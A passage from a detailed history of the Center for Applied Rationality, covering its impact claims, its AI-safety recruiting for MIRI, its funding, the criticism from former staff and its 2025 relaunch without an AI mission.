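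CFAR also asked to interview 29 of its highest-impact alumni. It told them to describe what their "counterfactual" self would be doing, so that they could be positive without flattering CFAR. Two declined or did not reply, and CFAR dropped five more because it seemed not to have affected their paths much. Staff had picked all 29 partly because CFAR's influence on them seemed plausible, so those five cases are a reason for caution about the survey. Staff judged that 13 of the remaining 22 had gained at least as much expected impact as an effective altruism organisation gets from a new hire. CFAR acknowledged that its method would also tend to miss anyone it had drawn away from better work.

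### Did the special programmes do more good?

CFAR (2017) told donors in its year-end appeal that a disproportionate amount of its impact came from special programmes. The main evidence was a rating of each person's gain on a scale from 0.1 to 10. The average gain per participant was about 3.3 times as large for AI programmes as for mainline workshops.

That figure is the average of two calculations. Suppose someone with a rating of 6 attended a mainline workshop and later the summer programme. One method credits 6 to each event, which counts the same gain twice, and gives a ratio of 3.7. The other credits all 6 to the mainline workshop because it came first, and gives 2.9. The choice of method makes little difference to the answer.

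Selection is a much bigger problem, because a course that admits people who are already involved and promising will have impressive graduates even if it teaches them little. Among people involved in effective altruism or the rationality community before their first CFAR event, 32% qualified as having increased their impact, compared with 14% of the rest. All 12 of the interviewed alumni who worked directly on AI safety had known about the subject before CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. Staff had recognised most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived.

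The ratings also favoured the AI programmes, because these were designed to lead to the kinds of jobs that scored well. CFAR's staff decided what counted as impact, and they gave the highest average scores to people working at MIRI and at effective altruism or AI organisations.

The interviews provide somewhat better evidence. Of the nine people doing technical safety work, four said that a special AI programme was the most influential part of their contact with CFAR, although only about one in nine CFAR programmes had an AI focus. The sample is small, but these people were comparing parts of their own experience, which avoids some of the selection problem. The special programmes probably did more per participant to move people into AI safety jobs, though the factor of 3.3 is likely too high. They also cost more to run and brought in less revenue, so their advantage per dollar was smaller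 still. CFAR could have tested the claim by tracking applicants it narrowly rejected.

In December 2016 Salamon had promised to make people's beliefs more accurate, which even a reliable ratio would not have measured. The report mostly counts jobs, career plans and donations. CFAR found it easier to estimate its influence on a person's change of career than on their skills. It could not tell how far its 2016 course for machine learning researchers had achieved its purpose of making them think more carefully about AI.

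### Money and the tie to MIRI

CFAR and MIRI were separate organisations in the same city but worked closely together. Staff from both taught at AIRCS, and in November 2017 the two held a five-day joint workshop that CFAR (2017) called an "attempted mind-meld". When MIRI considered leaving Berkeley in 2020, a CFAR instructor said CFAR mostly felt the same way.

Recruiting for MIRI also helped CFAR raise money. When the Open Philanthropy Project awarded CFAR $1,035,000 in 2016, it wrote that it had doubts about CFAR's management and had seen only limited improvement in two years. It named one possible exception, the 2015 summer programme, which it understood had been fairly successful at finding staff for MIRI. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes the passage. Part of the grant was for scholarships so that promising effective altruists could attend workshops.

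CFAR announced the following January that its winter 2017 fundraiser had raised $759,829, against a target of $740,000. In February it reported that individuals had given $768,000, and late gifts may account for the difference. Salamon told prospective donors, in a comment on *CFAR 2017 Retrospective* (2017), that the good CFAR did was almost proportional to the number of free programmes it could run, because those could focus on AI.

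In its "Financial Overview: 2018-2020", CFAR (2019) put its 2018 revenue at about $2.2 million. Half came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on such risks, and included $800,000 for the down payment on the Bodega Bay house. Excluding that sum from both figures, the charity provided roughly a fifth of the year's income. In the first eleven months of 2019, CFAR received about $1.5 million, 84% from grants and 16% from workshop fees. MIRI also owed it roughly $215,000 for running AIRCS and the summer programme.

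Salamon (2025), in *What's going on at CFAR?*, wrote more bluntly that a large majority of donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, for other safety work, or because they thought it would help in some other way. She added that many workshop guests from effective altruism were more willing to pay the fee because they expected to become better effective altruists. She gives no figures, but she was in a position to know, and the grant record fits her account. For nearly five of those years, CFAR officially favoured no cause, although most of its donors were already giving because of AI risk.

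### What happened to the blog

The blog was slow to reflect CFAR's focus on AI. In CFAR's updates archive, no title or opening line mentions AI until 16 December 2017, when CFAR published its impact report and fundraising appeal. By then the blog had been shrinking for years.

| Year | Posts | Posted by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3 | Muehlhauser 3 |
| 2013 | 37 | Libresco 30, Galef 4, Muehlhauser 2, Amodei 1 |
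| 2014 | 10 | Galef 8, Libresco 1, Amodei 1 |
| 2015 | 8 | Galef 5, McIntyre 3 |
| 2016 | 2 | Salamon 1, Sabien 1 |
| 2017 | 7 | Michaud 5, Smith 1, Keys 1 |
| 2018 | 5 | Telleen-Lawton 4, Michaud 1 |
| 2019 | 6 | Telleen-Lawton 6 |
| 2020 | 1 | Garrett 1 |

The steepest fall in the number of posts came in 2014, almost three years before the AI announcement, and the number rose in the year after the announcement. Changes in who wrote for the blog explain most of this. Excluding Libresco's posts, the blog had seven in 2013, nine in 2014 and eight in 2015. Her last post appeared in June 2014. Galef's last appeared in October 2015, and CFAR published only two posts the next year. The third regular writer of that period, Peter McIntyre, had been an intern.

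The kind of writing on the blog changed after the announcement. Of the 19 posts from 2017 to 2020, ten are newsletters and nine are about fundraising, finances, the venue, CFAR's results or its handling of misconduct. None is an essay on how to think. CFAR's successive executive directors, Pete Michaud and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, wrote 16 of the 19.

Some of the more substantial writing had moved to LessWrong. Salamon explained the AI focus there, and in December 2019 CFAR staff answered questions in a thread that drew 329 comments. The move cannot account for the blog's decline in 2014, because Muehlhauser and Galef were already posting the same essays in both places in 2013. A narrower audience better explains the newsletters. Michaud copied the 2017 ones from a mailing list for alumni, who already knew the techniques. CFAR was also looking for a small number of people with particular talents,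 and essays on topics such as procrastination were an inefficient way to find them. No one at CFAR gave this as the reason, so it is a guess.

There is no sign that CFAR distorted the counts by deleting posts when it redesigned its website, although the early years are hard to check. For the later years, someone who asked *How is it going with CFAR?* in 2020 noted that the latest newsletter on the website was from December, which matches the archive. A saved copy of CFAR's front page from after December 2019 lists six posts, all still in the archive with the same dates. The front page left out three posts from the same period, all about CFAR's response to allegations of abuse.

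In September 2018 several people publicly accused a member of the alumni community of serious abuse. CFAR apologised and banned him, and made the ban permanent in November. It also disbanded a volunteer alumni council that had earlier advised that a ban was unnecessary, and took the blame for giving the council too little support and oversight. In March 2019 Telleen-Lawton published a longer account of CFAR's mistakes, in which he called the allegations credible. The January 2019 newsletter, which did appear on the front page, also began with the subject. CFAR held no fundraiser in 2018 because of the affair, and in April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, gave it $150,000 to help cover the shortfall.

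### The workshops stop

CFAR was short of money again by the end of 2019. Open Philanthropy, which had given about $500,000 a year since 2016, had decided to end its general support and offered a final $375,000. CFAR estimated that it had enough money to last about 12 months, and it wanted enough for 18.

CFAR held one mainline workshop and one AIRCS workshop in early 2020. At the beginning of March it cancelled all in-person events for the rest of the year because of the coronavirus, including a workshop due to start within a week. That workshop was to have been the final exam for a class of new instructors, so CFAR also ended their training programme. Staff then took a sabbatical until about September to study and work on their own projects.

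The archive's only post of the year, CFAR's *December Newsletter* by Elizabeth Garrett, appeared on 29 December. It opened with "We continue to exist!" and said that CFAR had been very quiet. Garrett described an experiment in coaching alumni for $40 an hour, a "naturalism" school that approached rationality more like botany than like a coding course, and a first attempt at an online workshop, for staff of the note-taking company Roam. Her only mention of AI was the AIRCS workshop at the start of the year. She wrote that there would be no winter fundraiser, but that readers who had profited from cryptocurrency were welcome to donate.

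## Silence, reassessment and return, 2021 to 2026

CFAR's updates archive has no posts dated 2021, 2023 or 2024. In September 2025, CFAR wrote and backdated entries on workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022 and a mini-workshop in June 2025. CFAR (2025) says it "went pretty quiet until mid-2025". For most of that time, the newest post on the blog was Garrett's newsletter of December 2020.

### Was CFAR defunct?

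The blog had no new posts, so people took their questions about CFAR to LessWrong, where in October 2021 they discussed to what extent it had been a recruiting ground. One reader took Salamon to mean that it largely had been from 2018 to 2020 but no longer was, and complained that it was misleading to deny this only for the present.

The following May, niplav (2022) reported in *What is Going On With CFAR?* that people were calling CFAR "defunct" or "inactive", and asked for the facts so that others could take up its work if it had stopped. Salamon, replying from an experimental workshop of ten people, wrote that CFAR was not defunct and had no secret projects. It had four core staff, all part-time and paid by the hour. A "telos committee" decided how to spend its money by checking that a person felt real purpose in a project, without asking whether anyone else was convinced. CFAR had dropped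 every activity in which nobody felt that purpose, including the mainline workshops.

She added as an afterthought that, in practice, she had mostly been trying to help MIRI recruit, and only to a lesser extent trying to develop an art of rationality. MIRI had closed the research programmes it used to recruit for, so recruitment no longer gave her a reason to run workshops at scale. The coronavirus had stopped the workshops in 2020, and the loss of that purpose helps to explain why they did not soon restart.

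Sabien, who had left CFAR and was working at MIRI, thought "defunct" was a reasonable description of CFAR. He wrote in *What is going on with CFAR* that his impression was that it had always been more about "the AI fight" than about general rationality, had not served that fight especially well, and had fizzled out. He later withdrew at least some of what he wrote in the thread. Someone who had quit CFAR at the beginning of 2021 advised against working there in the hope of becoming a good instructor, because it was "unusually likely to be bad for you".

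One reader urged Salamon to put her answer on CFAR's website. The site was still several years out of date in September 2025. Salamon had explained in the thread that CFAR gave public communication a low priority partly because it was no longer trying to take on any public role.

### Narrative syncing

Salamon also began to write about what she thought had gone wrong. Her *Narrative Syncing* (2022) describes a kind of sentence whose main purpose is to get a group to think or talk about something in the same way. "We don't shout around here" is an example when the speaker is setting a norm, but "It will probably rain tomorrow" is not, because saying it doesn't affect the weather. Narrative syncing is often useful, and people need it to set the rules of a game or the time of a meeting, but it causes problems when they mistake it for information.

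Salamon's main example comes from the AIRCS workshops that CFAR ran with MIRI. "Alec", a composite of several participants, asks which careers he should consider to help with AI risk. She answers truthfully that she isn't sure, that her own models are confused, and that he should try to form his own view of the problem. Alec is frustrated and wonders why he came. In a second version, she tells him to study machine learning or computer engineering and apply to safety organisations. Alec is satisfied, but she feels vaguely dirty.

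She later interpreted Alec's question as asking what he had to do before she, MIRI and the effective altruism community would count him as a real member of the effort. In her second answer she had told him, though it sounded like a forecast about what would reduce the risk. She now thought she should have said openly that the group had no approved answer and wanted people to work out their own.

She saw two harms in the disguised kind. People change their beliefs in response to what is really a social move, and others become reluctant to disagree. The test proposed in a comment on *Narrative syncing* is whether people feel pressure not to disagree with the sentence. In 2025 Salamon wrote that her work for CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI had involved too much of this sort of coordination. In 2016 she had promised to improve people's accuracy without spreading a message. The Alec example shows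 how an instructor could spread one anyway, just by answering a question about careers.

### Why CFAR did not get further

The second post grew out of niplav's thread. In *Comment reply* (2022), subtitled "my low-quality thoughts on why CFAR didn't get farther", Salamon guessed that CFAR had drifted the way many self-help movements do. Staff kept classes that they found convincing and that students liked and seemed changed by, but did too little to find out whether a class helped anyone make progress on a hard problem outside the workshop.

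Salamon had hoped that caring about AI safety would prevent this, since people who want humanity to survive need methods that work. But it takes a very long time to learn whether a technique has made AI safer. CFAR could see much sooner whether a technique led people to take up safety careers, admire the staff or defer to MIRI, and Salamon thought these signals had made her work worse.

Her case study is internal double crux, a version of double crux that one person does alone. She developed it from the way she and other mathematically minded people read a textbook. After accepting that a proof is sound, they keep questioning themselves until they see why the theorem has to be true. In CFAR's exercise, which took about 90 minutes, participants held a similar conversation with themselves about AI risk. They compared their abstract arguments with what they actually expected to happen until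 they reached a view that every part of them could accept.

Salamon gave the exercise a prominent place at AIRCS and the summer fellows programme, in significant part because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. In hindsight she thought it often let a person's verbal reasoning override the rest of the mind, even when the reasoning was wrong. She describes a man she calls Bob, who had burnt out badly doing AI safety work. After a session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out. He went back to the work and burnt out again about a year later.

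At AIRCS, which she helped organise, she also wanted to impress participants. MIRI's research was secret, so she reasoned that they could judge it only by how well the staff seemed to think. She therefore avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, often kept quiet when her own opinion went against MIRI's and was probably wrong, and chose classes partly to make the staff look competent. Arthur, the applicant from France, also held back at AIRCS.

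Salamon called all this personal guesswork, and she had not consulted most of her former colleagues. A few stories like Bob's cannot show how often internal double crux did harm. She also noted that, as an exception, programmes that supported MIRI's research sometimes showed whether a technique worked, because the researchers either made progress or didn't. Her statements about her own motives deserve more weight because they reflect badly on her and she knows her motives best.

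### The relaunch

CFAR ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022. In its announcement, it said it wanted to stop offering people a product and have everyone build something together. It then held no mainline workshop for three years. On 29 May 2025, it posted "We're not dead!" on LessWrong and advertised an experimental mini-workshop in Berkeley the following week.

CFAR returned fully that September, when it announced two pilot workshops, one in California on 5–9 November and one near Austin, Texas, on 21–25 January 2026. It also asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, to avoid claiming to be the one official centre. Several readers found this ungrammatical, and CFAR soon asked for it only where convenient. The website used the phrase "narrative bankruptcy", presumably modelled on "email bankruptcy", which means giving up on a backlog of messages and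 starting again.

The workshop's length, class size and shared house were the same as in the early years, but the price now depended on income. People under 25 or earning less than $75,000 a year paid $2,000, and those earning more than $170,000 paid $5,000. Salamon estimated that the full price when CFAR started was about $5,500 in 2025 dollars. Participants could ask for a refund if they decided two weeks later that the workshop had not been worth it. All the instructors were now very part-time, an arrangement Yudkowsky had recommended years earlier, when Salamon did not believe him.

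About two-thirds of the classes were old ones, including the inner simulator, trigger-action plans and double crux. CFAR had stopped teaching internal double crux at mainline workshops shortly before 2020 and did not bring it back. Most of the new material concerned what CFAR calls "who-ness", roughly a person's pride, spark and sense of being the author of their own life. Salamon said she had no technical definition, but pointed to familiar experiences, such as the energy people get when someone notices a detail they worked hard on. One new class taught people to notice when they had judged someone by answering a quick substitute question, and then to check the judgement by talking to the person.

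The current mission page fits this change. CFAR now describes its aim as an arena where "rationality geeks" can trade notes about how their minds work. The page does not mention AI researchers or effective altruists, whom Salamon had also named in 2016, and it lists AI as one danger among several. That list may be older than the relaunch. The page compares what one person could do in 1018, 1918 and 2008, which are 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2018. If CFAR wrote the passage in 2018, it was presenting AI to the public as one problem among several the same year it began the AIRCS workshops.

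### Sabien's warning

In a comment under the September announcement, Sabien wrote that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He had worked at CFAR for three years but had not dealt with it since. He argued that a CFAR workshop makes people vulnerable because they spend days away from home rethinking their goals and habits among higher-status instructors. He did not trust some of the staff to take proper care of people in that state. In June 2022 he had emailed one of those staff members to say that this person should have no part in any such project, but had received no reply.

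He accused certain staff members of having agendas, often undisclosed, that they sometimes put ahead of participants' interests. He thought that more than 95% of participants had not suffered from this. But he distinguished professionals who always put the people in their care first from those who do so except when they see an interesting use for someone, and he would not want anyone he loved in the care of the second kind.

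Salamon replied that she had always felt a duty of care, and that when she had an agenda, such as recruiting for AI safety, she had generally told the participant. She acknowledged mistakes concerning narrative syncing and the way she had set up the community, but denied failing in her obligations to individuals. Another commenter observed that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased by it, although others trust them more.

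A former member of the AIRCS staff largely supported her but described the arrangement as strange. Circling took up about a quarter of the programme. Staff would have deep personal conversations with participants, try to help them, and then decide fairly quickly in a meeting that someone had not made the cut, which could feel callous. The commenter knew of no case in which staff had exploited or mistreated anyone, and asked to hear of any.

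Sabien would not give details and said he was being as specific as he could. One reader objected that a warning without particulars leaves CFAR with nothing to answer and gives people something to gossip about for years. The objection is fair, and without details outsiders cannot judge the most serious part of Sabien's charge. A commenter whom Salamon calls Tsvi was milder. He is evidently Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the successes in CFAR's 2017 case studies. He wrote that CFAR had often been very helpful, to him among others, but had also "not infrequently" damaged people's thinking, because it did not let newcomers help write the group's story.

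In a longer reply, Salamon conceded that she had hurt some people by trying to talk to parts of their minds that could not cope with outside pressure. Most of them were not mainline participants. Many were desperate to matter to AI safety, and some believed their lives would be worthless unless they kept working at CFAR or MIRI, so they stayed in jobs that most people would have left.

Psychosis also came up in the thread. CFAR had advised anyone with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend workshops, or at least to consult a psychiatrist first. Salamon knew of two full-blown episodes during or soon after a workshop, among about 1,800 people who had attended events of at least 4.5 days. She also knew of a third, in someone who had been about to attend. These numbers are too small to show whether the workshops raised the risk, and CFAR may not have heard of every case.

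One alumnus had a different regret. Ten years earlier, CFAR had finally moved him to start studying how to help make AI more powerful, and he now thought this had been a bad thing for CFAR to do.

### The December self-criticism

CFAR thought its November workshop, the first mainline one since 2022, went quite well. In late December Salamon published *What’s going on at CFAR?*, partly to raise money and partly to start an open conversation. She wrote that she could not run the old workshops now because they contained too much that she could no longer stomach.

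Her first complaint was about how she had valued the guests. She had been constantly afraid of AI risk and felt she was in an emergency. At workshops she tried to put this aside and take an interest in the people there, but she was also there to make progress on AI. She most valued guests who might do good safety research, especially if they had mathematical or programming talent and thought somewhat as MIRI did. Next came people who might donate, organise alumni or spread the culture. She was too tired to care much about someone who simply made things well or did research in an unfamiliar way.

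Salamon thought she and other leaders had passed these narrow tastes on to the alumni. The lawyer who objected to the AI focus in 2016 had predicted something similar.

She also disliked that CFAR had tried to do something "to" its guests. Many guests came to be made more rational, and so better effective altruists, and some staff wanted them there for the same reason. Instructors also claimed more authority than she now thinks they had earned. Her new rule is not to try hard to change people unless she tries equally hard to hear them and lets them change her. She went further here than in her replies to Sabien three months earlier, because she now agreed that CFAR's plans for AI had affected how it treated its guests, though she still did not say that it had breached a duty to anyone.

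The staff had suffered as well. Many worked more than 60 hours a week, and Salamon compared the effect on them to the scars of a travelling band. She feared public criticism because she thought even a few critics could destroy staff morale. She had dealt with this fear partly by withholding information about how CFAR worked, so that people could not criticise its plans. This may partly explain why the blog had told readers so little about the AI programmes.

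Salamon listed the problem of power over guests as "looks solved". Her evidence was mostly the mood in November. Instructors felt relaxed and enjoyed reading the exit surveys. Participants gave their highest rating to a three-and-a-half-hour session in which they took turns of about ten minutes directing a partner to help them with whatever they liked. Similar past sessions had left many people feeling hurried or attacked. Jack Carroll, an instructor, told her it was the first time they had liked the participants instead of feeling at war with them. Carroll later called this an exaggeration, but said the old workshops had made them feel like a representative of CFAR with something to sell.

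All of this is encouraging, but it is too early to say "solved" after one workshop and a small pilot. Happy exit surveys would not reveal subtle damage, and Salamon herself had written in September that the old workshops probably did some that neither guests nor staff could easily notice.

In a companion post, CFAR listed problems it had not solved. Some staff thought that the old techniques helped with quick insights but made it harder to exercise, study a textbook for months or be happy in a steady job, though at least two readers said that CFAR had helped them exercise more. CFAR also could not explain how its workshops changed people, which made it hard to check for unwanted effects. Salamon, who wrote that she was speaking from experience, worried that guests who practised deferring to instructors, on the vague promise that it would help with AI risk, might later defer to the leaders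 of a cult.

Salamon wrote that CFAR no longer works backwards from any goal of improving how AI turns out, recruiting safety researchers or influencing policy. She called her own motives "complicated" and promised a separate post about them. Leah Libresco, who had written most of the early blog, welcomed the change in a comment. She recalled that even in her year at CFAR, some colleagues were clearly there because they saw it as their best way to reduce existential risk, though that was not her own reason.

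### Money, and 2026

When CFAR gave up the AI mission, it lost the argument that had attracted most of its donors. Salamon also stopped making a special appeal to effective altruists and stopped presenting instructors as experts whose knowledge was worth buying. She hoped people would now pay because they enjoyed the workshops and saw results in their own lives, but she did not know whether enough would. If not, she planned to close CFAR rather than return to the old approach.

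In December 2025 CFAR had about $129,000, enough for roughly four months. It expected the following net costs for 2026.

| Item | Expected net cost |
|---|---|
| Administration | $72,000 |
| Bodega Bay venue, after rentals and savings | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| Four mainline workshops | $130,600 |
| Curriculum development | $25,000 |

These add up to between $247,600 and $277,600. The workshops, once a source of income, were now the largest expense. The November workshop alone had lost about $28,400. CFAR set a basic fundraising target of $125,000 and a higher one of $200,000, and could sell the venue in an emergency. It also expected a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, so it still had some ties to its earlier circle of funders.

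CFAR held the Austin workshop in January. In February a participant in the November workshop published *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* (2026), partly because they had found surprisingly little online about what happens at one. On 16 June Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, announced another for 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area. CFAR had therefore outlasted its four months of money, but by mid-June it had held only one of the four workshops Salamon had expected in 2026. CFAR's full announcement promised something like a "mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists", with the classic techniques and ideas from other philosophical traditions, and did not mention AI.
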